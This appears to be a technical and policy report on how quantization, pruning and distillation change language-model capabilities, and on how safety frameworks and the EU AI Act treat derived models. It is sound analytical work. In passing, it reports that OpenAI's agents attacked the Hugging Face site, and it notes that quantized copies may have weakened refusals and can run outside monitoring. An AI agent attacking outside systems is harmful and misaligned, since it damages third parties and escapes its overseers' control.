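Accuracy may collapse because rounding changes which neurons are active. The sign of a value called the gate largely determines whether a neuron is active. In the 2-bit copy, rounding flipped more than 30 percent of these signs, and the copy's most active neurons barely overlapped with the original's. Small rounding errors leave most signs unchanged, but many signs flip together once the errors are as large as the gate values, so a gradual increase in error could cause an abrupt failure.

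The researchers made similar internal measurements on broader tests and on copies made with AWQ. The 3-bit copies still showed signal degradation, while the 2-bit copies showed collapse.

| Precision of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.4% | 56.8% | none |
| 4 bits | 61.4% | 51.3% | signal degradation |
| 3 bits | 49.1% | 10.2% | signal degradation |
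| 2 bits | 24.2% | 1.0% | computation collapse |

At 3 bits, the model had lost most of its accuracy in mathematics, but its internal states still partly matched the original's, so a test score can collapse before the computation does. The bit widths in the table also depend on the quantization method. With one scale per row and simple rounding, most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested were already badly degraded at 3 bits, with losses that look more like computation collapse. Zhou and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure aren't tied to particular bit widths.

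Signal degradation could be repaired without retraining. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the repair kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average to 4.25 bits per weight, and amplified the output of the layer with the most confident prediction. The repaired model correctly answered 75 percent of the questions that the 4-bit copy had failed. Similar repairs recovered between 64 and 81 percent in three other models. These tests included only questions that the 4-bit copies had failed, so the starting scores were zero. If the repair changed none of the 4-bit copy's correct answers to wrong ones, LLaMA-3.1-8B would go from 73 to 93 percent of the original model's correct answers.

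The same kinds of repair failed at 2 bits. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first two layers to 2 bits and kept the other 30 layers at 16 bits, accuracy fell from 100 to 42 percent on questions that even the 4-bit copy had answered correctly. With the first six layers at 2 bits, it fell to 2.5 percent. Adding a small correction table to each weight table didn't help either, and the researchers concluded that such a model would need retraining.

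A low score from a 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that the capability is gone. Changing the rounding method can restore some of it. The 4-bit copy made with AWQ correctly answered 28 percent of the questions that the GPTQ copy failed. This evidence comes mostly from tests of recalling single facts, and Zhou and colleagues leave complex reasoning to future work.

### Whether more training makes a model more fragile

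Two parents of similar size can react very differently to the same rounding. One proposed reason is how much text they trained on. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models, quantized them and fitted this formula to the loss they gained:

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight after quantization. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results. Quantization adds more loss if the model was trained on more text, less if it has more weights, and exponentially more as the number of bits falls. The fitted values of a and b are similar, so the extra loss depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight.

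This may be because a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it. The formula implies that extra training eventually makes the quantized model worse, because rounding adds more loss than the training removed. Most of the models had 30 to 220 million weights, and the researchers checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion. They trained the models on up to about 1,000 tokens per weight, half the ratio used for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

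In this formula, each bit removed multiplies the extra loss by the same factor, so there is no cliff. If that factor were 5, an extra loss of 0.02 nats at 5 bits would become 0.1 at 4 bits, 0.5 at 3 and 2.5 at 2.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) later reproduced the trend but challenged the explanation. The study quantized hundreds of checkpoints from public training runs, with models of up to 32 billion weights and up to 15 trillion training tokens. The developers of one model, SmolLM3, held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. After an early rise, the damage from quantization stayed roughly level throughout this period, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end.

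Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. When they lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training, as Kumar and colleagues had, quantization again did more damage to models trained on more text. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly with added text in a model with 70 million weights and didn't grow at all in one with 160 million. The amount of text therefore can't be the whole cause, and the formula doesn't include the learning rate. They also found that models were easier to quantize after training with a higher peak learning rate or after averaging the weights from several checkpoints.

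Their explanation is that lowering the learning rate leaves the model in a sharper valley of the loss. Near the bottom of such a valley, a small change to the weights raises the loss by roughly:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in weights)²

In a model with 160 million weights, both curvature and the damage from quantization rose as the learning rate fell. Rounding changed the weights less in models trained at lower rates but did more damage, because the loss rose more steeply around them. This link to curvature is a hypothesis. The curvature approximation also holds only for small changes to the weights, so it can't be used to locate a collapse at 2 or 3 bits.

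The later stages of training also affect how much quantization damages a model. In SmolLM3, training on long texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, training on general reasoning increased it, and the fine-tuning that followed reduced it again. A developer who releases two versions of the same base model can't assume that both will stay accurate under the same compression.

### Phase transitions in pruned networks

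*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (Pesce, He and Caldarelli, 2026) argues that a pruned network fails in a way similar to a phase transition in physics, where a system changes from one state to another at a critical point. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism at a certain temperature. In a pruned network, retained density takes the place of temperature.

They tested two small image classifiers, a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one, on handwritten digits and handwritten Japanese characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 steps, retraining after each. The networks lost up to 98 percent of their connections with little effect on accuracy. The fully connected network then failed abruptly with about 1 percent left. Near the point of failure, the researchers described accuracy with a power law:

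accuracy ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

Here p is the share of connections left, p_c is the critical share and μ is the critical exponent, which describes the shape of the fall. Laws of this form are typical of second-order phase transitions, in which a quantity falls continuously to its floor instead of jumping. Pesce and colleagues fitted a similar law to how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the ten classes. The exponents were broadly consistent, and they infer that the failure follows a common pattern, largely independent of architecture and data. The results for one of the four pairings of network and data were too noisy to give a reliable exponent.

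This evidence is a narrow basis for a universal law. Strictly speaking, phase transitions occur only in infinitely large systems, so physicists check whether a change becomes sharper as the system grows. Pesce and colleagues tested only one size of each network, and they limit their conclusion to simple architectures. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), another physics account, also concerns networks far simpler than a language model. Pesce and colleagues also retrained their pruned networks. They report that without retraining, performance degrades rapidly and the critical behaviour is hard to see, but engineers often prune language models without retraining them.

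The closest comparison in large language models comes from removing whole layers. Each layer adds its output to a running state:

new state = old state + output of the layer

If a layer barely changes its input, removing it barely changes what the next layer receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues used this to prune seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). They found the block of layers whose input and output were most alike, deleted it and briefly retrained the model.

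As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost level at first, then fell sharply to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fall came after about 20 percent of the layers were removed in the Qwen models, 25 percent in Phi-2, 35 percent in Mistral-7B and 45 to 55 percent in the LLaMA-2 family. Over the same range, the retrained models' loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and smoothly.

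Gromov and colleagues connect this contrast to the argument that some jumps come from the choice of metric. The contrast doesn't prove that the fall in accuracy is an artefact of the metric, because accuracy was measured on exam questions and loss on web text. A model could forget many of the facts in an exam and still predict most of the words on a web page. Before retraining, the loss also rose fairly sharply to the level of guessing, at roughly the same points as accuracy fell. On school mathematics, removing any number of layers did some harm.

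Redundancy could make accuracy stay level and then fall suddenly, without any phase transition. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li et al., 2025) describes earlier experiments in which later parts of a network partly compensated for parts that researchers had removed. Accuracy would hold up until this spare capacity ran out.

For large language models, "phase transition" is still an analogy. Some researchers use the term loosely for any threshold. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026), for example, applies it to the finding that masking 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability. The layer-removal experiments show abrupt failure, but they don't provide critical exponents or show that the drop is sharper in larger models. The best evidence for two distinct states is Zhou and colleagues' contrast between signal degradation and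 computation collapse. However, they tested only whole numbers of bits, so the change between 3 and 2 bits could be abrupt or gradual.

### Predicting a cliff for a new model

A theory of collapse would be most useful to developers if it could predict from the parent model alone how much pruning makes accuracy collapse. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) attempts this by using the parent's activations to calculate free energy, a quantity from statistical physics. The paper reports that this method can estimate the critical amount of pruning up to 550 times faster than repeated trials, but the largest language models it names are early ones such as GPT-2 and T5. In a newer experiment by the same team on a small language model, correctness dropped at the largest cut, 22 percent. The team considers this consistent with a threshold but not proof of one, because the cuts also differed in which neurons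 they removed.

Two other measurements on the parent model can reveal particular risks, but neither gives the compression setting at which accuracy will collapse. A single pass through the model is enough to find its super weights, and comparing the states between layers shows which layers are probably safest to delete.

Kumar and colleagues' formula gives a number, but they stress its general form over the fitted constants, which can vary greatly with small differences in training. Cheng and colleagues' fitted formulas likewise worked well only close to what they had already measured. For a new model family or compression method, the only dependable way so far to find the point where accuracy collapses is to compress the model at several settings and test each copy.

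## What a distilled model keeps and loses

A developer can round a parent model's weights to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits and test each copy, but distillation has no such series of settings. A student's capabilities depend on its size, what it learned before distillation, how long it trains and what the teacher's examples cover. Changing any of these produces a different model from the same teacher.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

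Loss on ordinary text is the easiest result to predict. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from scratch and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

student's loss = T + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

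T is the teacher's loss, N the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. G reflects how hard the teacher is for this student to imitate:

G = (1 / T^c₀) × (1 + (T / (d × S))^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

S is the loss the student would reach if it trained on the same amount of text without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted constants. G grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to match.

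Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term of the student's loss and raises the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 nats while the second term rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The student's loss falls from 2.7 to 2.6. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.2 and the second term rises to 0.5, the student's loss returns to 2.7. Busbridge and colleagues saw this reversal, called the capacity gap, in their experiments.

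Earlier work treated the capacity gap as a matter of size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for any student size. In Busbridge and colleagues' results, the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce the same student if their losses are equal. The best teacher also depends on how much training the student gets, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

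The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 percent, but it is a limited guide to capability. With positive constants, it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, although some students in the experiments beat their teachers. It also predicts only the loss on web text, and even small errors in loss can matter for capability. At a loss of 2.3 nats, a 1 percent error is 0.023 nats, not far below the 0.03-nat increase that cut success on the earlier 50-step task from 36 to 8 percent.

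### Students and same-size models without a teacher

Busbridge and colleagues also compared students with models of the same size trained on ordinary text. The students reached a lower loss with a modest amount of text, but ordinary training always caught up when given enough text or computation. This is because ordinary training can find the best solution a model of that size allows, while a student is limited by its teacher unless the teacher is exactly the right one. Ordinary training needed more computation to catch up with larger students.

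These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce a single student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total computation. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses. In those cases, counting only the student's own training leaves out most of the computation that went into producing it.

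Published results on distillation are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's AFM as model families in which distillation produced lower loss and higher task scores than ordinary pretraining. They also cite a 2024 report that found the opposite.

### Reasoning that is too hard to learn from

DeepSeek's R1 students learned from text that their teacher wrote, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares how much students of different sizes gain from long, reflective reasoning and from short solutions. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One 32-billion-weight teacher wrote the long solutions and another of the same size wrote the short ones. The scores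 are averages over five mathematics tests, and the number in each model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

| Student | After long reasoning | After short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
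| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better when trained on long ones. The smallest gaps mean little because one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. A single answer there moves the five-test average by 0.7 points, more than the gap for Llama-3.2-3B.

The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker. Li and colleagues compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion weights and one with 3 billion. The smaller teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion weights. Its advantage for the smaller Qwen students ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points.

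What a student model already knows also affects how much it learns. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, lost much less from training on long reasoning than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. If so, a small model with a strong background in virology could learn more from an expert teacher than expected for its size.

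The developer can also change the result by choosing different training examples. Training Qwen2.5-3B on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9 percent, above its score with either kind alone. When the same model learned only from long solutions by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, it scored 33.5 percent. A low score after one attempt at distillation therefore doesn't show that a small model can't learn the skill.

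### Sudden losses

A student can also lose accuracy abruptly when the teacher's examples get worse. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the student the same size and shortened the teacher's reasoning. They deleted parts of each solution, or had another model rewrite it more briefly, then fine-tuned students on the result. As the solutions got shorter, accuracy typically held up at first and then fell sharply.

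How far accuracy fell depended on which text was removed from the training solutions. The table gives LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics after training on the shortened solutions. One method used a trained filter to choose the cuts, and another chose them by how predictable the text was. The last column shows the second method's results when it could not cut numbers, operators or other mathematical text.

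| Target share of text kept | Trained filter | Predictability | Predictability, mathematics protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 90% | 64.6% | 63.2% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 59.4% | 42.2% | 63.2% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 60.8% |

Protecting the mathematics nearly doubled accuracy at the strongest setting. The main results list the unprotected figures under deletion of whole steps, but in their discussion Lyu and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to deleting single tokens. A check on Qwen2.5-7B supports their explanation. With a target of 70 percent of the text, deleting single tokens according to their predictability cut accuracy from 75.3 to 15.8 percent, while the trained filter left it at 74.1 percent. Even the worst of these results leaves retained capability at 0.21, so it does not meet the strict rule for a cliff.

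Other examples remained useful after much heavier cuts. After training on long solutions, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 27.1 percent on a harder set of mathematics tests. When trained on the solutions with half the text deleted, it scored between 23.4 and 28.7 percent, depending on the method. Lyu and colleagues explain that long solutions repeat the essential reasoning in several places, so almost any cut leaves some of it in place. On general exam questions, the most drastic rewriting raised accuracy from 35.4 to 43.4 percent.

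These students already had some skill in mathematics, so part of the fall may be damage to what they knew before. Cheng and colleagues' students also got worse when they trained repeatedly on the same small body of text.

The loss function can cause a collapse as well. In *CRISP* (2026), a model learns to reason more briefly by acting as its own teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model with an added instruction to be concise, and the researchers refresh this copy as training goes on. They compared the usual distillation loss with its reverse:

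reverse loss = Σ p(student) × log( p(student) / p(teacher) )

The usual loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, while the reverse loss uses the student's probability. In two runs with the same model size, instruction and problems, Qwen3-8B trained stably with the reverse loss but not with the usual loss. With the usual loss, its accuracy fell to near zero within about 100 steps, and its answers grew longer until they hit the length limit.

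### Abilities that vanish inside a small student

Average measures can miss the loss of a specific ability. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, with its student DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers and 82 million weights. The student began as a copy of every second layer of its teacher and was then trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the student is about a hundredth the size of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

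One task was to work out who receives something. After "Anna and Paul went to the park. Paul gave a ball to", the next word should be "Anna". GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8 percent of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2 percent. Guessing between the two names would score 50 percent, so DistilGPT-2 was systematically wrong. It may have favoured the name that appears twice, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this.

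The other task was to complete a range of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next two digits should be higher than 32. Accuracy on this task fell only from 94.0 to 87.3 percent.

Earlier research had traced each ability in GPT-2 to a circuit, a small group of components that work together. Many of these are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Both circuits depend on heads in layers 9 to 11, which the student lacks. For the year task, a head in the student's layer 4 took over the comparison that the teacher made in layer 9. Its attention pattern closely matched the original's, with an average correlation of 0.945. For the name task, no head in the student took over picking out the right name.

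Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's smaller number of layers. That is plausible, but two circuits in one pair of models are too few to establish it. They also didn't compare the student with a six-layer model trained without a teacher, so its failure on one task could come from its size or from the way it was distilled. The result does show that average loss is a poor guide to a single ability. The student's loss on two bodies of text was about 0.4 nats higher than the teacher's, and no one could have predicted from that figure which of the two tasks it would fail.

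### Students that do better than their teachers

In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. Some of the teachers were smaller than their students, and a student with more weights or more training can learn regularities that a weak teacher captured only roughly. A student can therefore score higher than its teacher, even when it learns only from the teacher's outputs.

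Self-distillation can also improve a model without a stronger teacher. *CRISP* trained models without correct answers or a larger model. Qwen3-14B's reasoning became 56 percent shorter on 500 competition problems, and its accuracy rose from 93.0 to 96.3 percent. On two harder tests, its accuracy held roughly level or fell modestly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student model DeepSeek released in 2025, improved on all five tests. The gain may come partly from avoiding errors in needlessly long reasoning, so the models may have learned little new. This makes no difference for a capability threshold, because the improved student is more capable than the one DeepSeek released.

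Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, is a more direct way for a student to surpass its teacher. Distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. A checker that marks mathematics or runs code gives credit for any correct answer, even one the teacher would never have found. Distillation can give the student enough skill to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then help it succeed more often. The gains aren't guaranteed, and *CRISP* cites work suggesting that such training can make a model overconfident and narrow the range of solutions it tries. The teacher's evaluation can't show how capable the student has become, because the extra skill comes from training the teacher never had.

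### Knowledge that the teacher doesn't pass on

Distillation can also fail to pass on a capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular capability from a model. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, and brief fine-tuning can bring it back.

The experiments used two kinds of small model. One had 100 million weights and had learned English and Korean, and the aim was to remove its Korean. The other had 300 million weights and had learned arithmetic, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division. For comparison, the experiments also included a clean model of each kind, trained without any of the unwanted material.

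Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the clean model's outputs. One started with the weights of the model that knew the unwanted material, and the other with random weights. Both came to match the clean model almost perfectly. They next fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point. The student that started from the old weights relearned the material quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the clean model. Two models can therefore give the same answers in a test but differ greatly in how easily someone can restore a dangerous skill.

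A clean model usually isn't available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had only been through unlearning. In arithmetic, one method cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8 to 1.3 percent and on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. Students that started from random weights and copied such teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the clean model. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had worked less well.

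The students in the language experiment trained on Korean documents as well as English ones, but they still learned little Korean. They were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which contained little useful information about Korean after unlearning. The teacher's weights may still have held the old knowledge, but the students started with fresh weights and had access only to the teacher's outputs.

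Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing the damage by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

A higher α destroys more of the old weights, and β sets the strength of the noise. As α rose, the models became harder to retrain on the unwanted material but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, they resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the original training data.

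The evidence on dangerous knowledge is more limited. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, using questions about biology and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful for building weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning in both subjects, but its score on general exam questions was 4.88 percent lower on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute this partly to limited training, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

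The protection depends on the student's starting weights. The absence of biology from R1's examples wouldn't by itself remove biology that DeepSeek's students had already learned. A pruned student such as Minitron may keep knowledge from its teacher's weights that its outputs don't reveal. A student that starts from random weights can still learn the missing material later, but it has to learn it as a new subject.

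### What size and the teacher's score predict

Among students of one family trained in the same way, size is a useful guide to capability. In Li and colleagues' results, each larger Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the one below it. Size is not a reliable guide across families. After training on the same long solutions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.0 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 58.2 percent, although the Llama model has more than twice as many weights. Qwen2.5-3B also beat Llama-3.1-8B, by 40.3 to 35.2 percent. In either pair, a rule that exempted students below a size between the two would have exempted the better model.

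The teacher's score on a dangerous capability is most informative about a student that starts from random weights and learns only from that teacher, across the full range of its outputs. If the teacher truly lacks the capability, such a student is unlikely to gain it, although it may surpass the teacher at tasks the teacher does only partly well. If the teacher has the capability, the student may still lose it, as DistilGPT-2 lost the ability to pick the right name.

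If the student was already a working model, its score before distillation may be a better starting point than the teacher's for estimating its abilities, especially in subjects that the training examples don't cover. The models in *CRISP* trained only on mathematics, and their accuracy on graduate-level science and general exam questions stayed about the same. If a developer distils only mathematics from a teacher that has crossed a biology threshold, the student's knowledge of biology will probably change little. But if the examples include laboratory troubleshooting, neither the teacher's score nor the student's earlier one gives a reliable estimate.

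None of these studies measured whether a student could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' proxy questions, which tested whether a model could relearn removed knowledge, not how much a student gains from a capable teacher. A developer who wants to know whether a student has crossed a threshold has to test the student itself. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune it, the test should include fine-tuning, because two models with matching outputs can differ greatly in how quickly they regain a capability.

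## How safety frameworks and laws treat compressed and distilled models

Rules differ on whether a developer has to test a derived model. OpenAI has a short rule for models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Laws based on training computation can exclude a distilled model even if they don't mention distillation.

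### OpenAI's footnote

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that those protections work. OpenAI's examples of deployments that need testing include "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

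Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, distilled, fine-tuned and quantized models ordinarily need no additional safety measures if their parent model fell below the High threshold. OpenAI doesn't mention pruning.

The problem is the exception for models suspected of a significant increase in capability. OpenAI gives no figure for such an increase and doesn't list what would count as a reason to suspect one. The evidence would most likely come from the benchmarks a company runs on any new product, which cover coding and mathematics more often than virology. A student model that learned laboratory troubleshooting from its training text could therefore go unnoticed.

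The footnote also exempts fewer models than it did in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biology. The footnote therefore can't exempt a model distilled from any of them in those two categories, though it still could in AI self-improvement, where none of the three reached High.

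The general rule applies to a model whose parent is High. If OpenAI distilled a student from GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it through the same service with the same monitoring, it could argue that the existing Safeguards Report covers the risk. In that case, its framework wouldn't require new tests. That argument would probably fail if OpenAI published the student's weights, because the framework lists releasing weights among the changes that can make earlier reports inapplicable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, decides unclear cases.

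The footnote leaves unclear how the exemption applies over several generations of distillation. Suppose OpenAI tests model A, distils B from A without testing it, and then distils C from B. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover C, because OpenAI never determined that B was below High. On a looser reading, each model would be compared only to the one before it, so small gains could accumulate.

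### Stricter rules after the summer of 2026

Besides the planned changes to the framework, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new rules for the company's own research. It came out in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and doesn't mention distilled or quantized models.

One OpenAI rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". Another requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. A student distilled from Astra would fall outside the first rule if it were weaker than Sol. The second rule applies to a named model instead of a level of capability, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a small student of Astra would still count as Astra. The answer affects how much computation is needed, since OpenAI estimates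 that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers. The strictest security rules apply to all cyber-related work either way.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. A newly distilled student model would presumably go through both. It is less clear whether either review would apply to a quantized copy of a model that is already public, because that model has already reached the last stage.

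### The EU's safe reference model

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, but its highest cybersecurity tier repeats that framework's Critical threshold almost word for word.

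The two documents also cover different models. The legal document applies only to models covered by the laws, and that coverage depends largely on how much compute was used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold. A student model distilled from a dangerous teacher could therefore take too little compute to fall under the legal document but still fall under the Preparedness Framework.

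Under the EU rules, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports that record the risk assessments for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which leaves the choice to the company.

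The phrase "similarly safe or safer" comes from Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 2 lets them compare a new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. A student model might therefore qualify as similarly safe or safer for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons.

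A model can serve as the reference if it has undergone the Code's full risk assessment and the developer judged its risks acceptable. It can also serve if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, so some references may never have had that assessment. Either way, the developer must know enough about the reference's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

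The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks for that risk. The two models must have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

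The score condition is harder to apply than it looks. Take the 322-question virology test again, and suppose that rounding flips 10 percent of the answers without making the model better or worse overall. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then:

√(0.10 / 322) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The scores would differ by more than 3.5 points through luck alone in about one comparison in twenty. If the developer ran four independent benchmarks, a copy as capable as its parent would score no higher than the parent on every one in only about one of 16 attempts, ignoring ties. A strict reading would therefore reject most equally capable copies, while a generous allowance for error would admit some that are more capable. The Code sets no figure for the safety margin, so its width is a matter of judgement.

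Quantization usually lowers scores, so a heavily quantized copy should easily meet the score condition. The other two conditions are harder to meet. If the parent runs only on the company's servers and the 4-bit copy runs on a laptop, an attacker can use the copy without being monitored, which is a materially different route to harm. If quantization has weakened the model's refusals, that is a difference in safeguards, but the condition covers only known differences, so it offers little protection if the developer never tested the copy's refusals.

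If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer avoids some of the most expensive duties. The developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk before release or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The developer must still identify the risks and run the lightweight benchmarks, because the comparison depends on them.

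If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or put the newer model through the full process. A new attack on the parent's safeguards could cause this loss, which would leave the status of every model that relied on the parent uncertain.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, allowed lighter treatment for a "safely derived model", which had to be derived from an assessed model. The final version drops that requirement. A developer can compare a student with its teacher, with an older model of the same size or with an unrelated model that the developer knows well. This suits distillation better, since much of a student's ability may come from training that its teacher never had. It also lets the developer choose the most convenient reference model that meets the conditions.

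### Triggers at other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have based their triggers mainly on gains in capability. The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and provides for external review. The 2025 version had a numerical trigger for full assessments, which Anthropic carried out when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.

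Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Meta's February 2025 framework covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

Under any of these rules, a 4-bit copy that scores slightly below its parent would rarely trigger a new assessment. That is reasonable if the only concern is added capability, but the copy could be just as capable as its parent and easier to misuse. A distilled model is more likely to count as new, but if it is weaker than the company's best model, a trigger based on frontier progress won't apply to it either.

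### How compute rules count a distilled model

Developers can estimate computation with a rule of thumb: training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of text, and generating text takes about 2 per weight for each token. If a teacher with 100 billion weights writes 1 trillion tokens and a new student with 30 billion weights trains on them once, generating the text takes about 2 × 10^23 operations and training the student takes about 1.8 × 10^23.

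generating the text: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³

training the student: 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³

The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read it, count the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total, along with the compute used for training and fine-tuning. The student's total is therefore 3.8 × 10²³ operations, about one twenty-sixth of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher that generates the data. If that training took 10²⁶ operations, the student would benefit from it while reporting a total less than half a percent as large. A model below the threshold can still be regulated, because the Commission can designate it on the basis of its capabilities.

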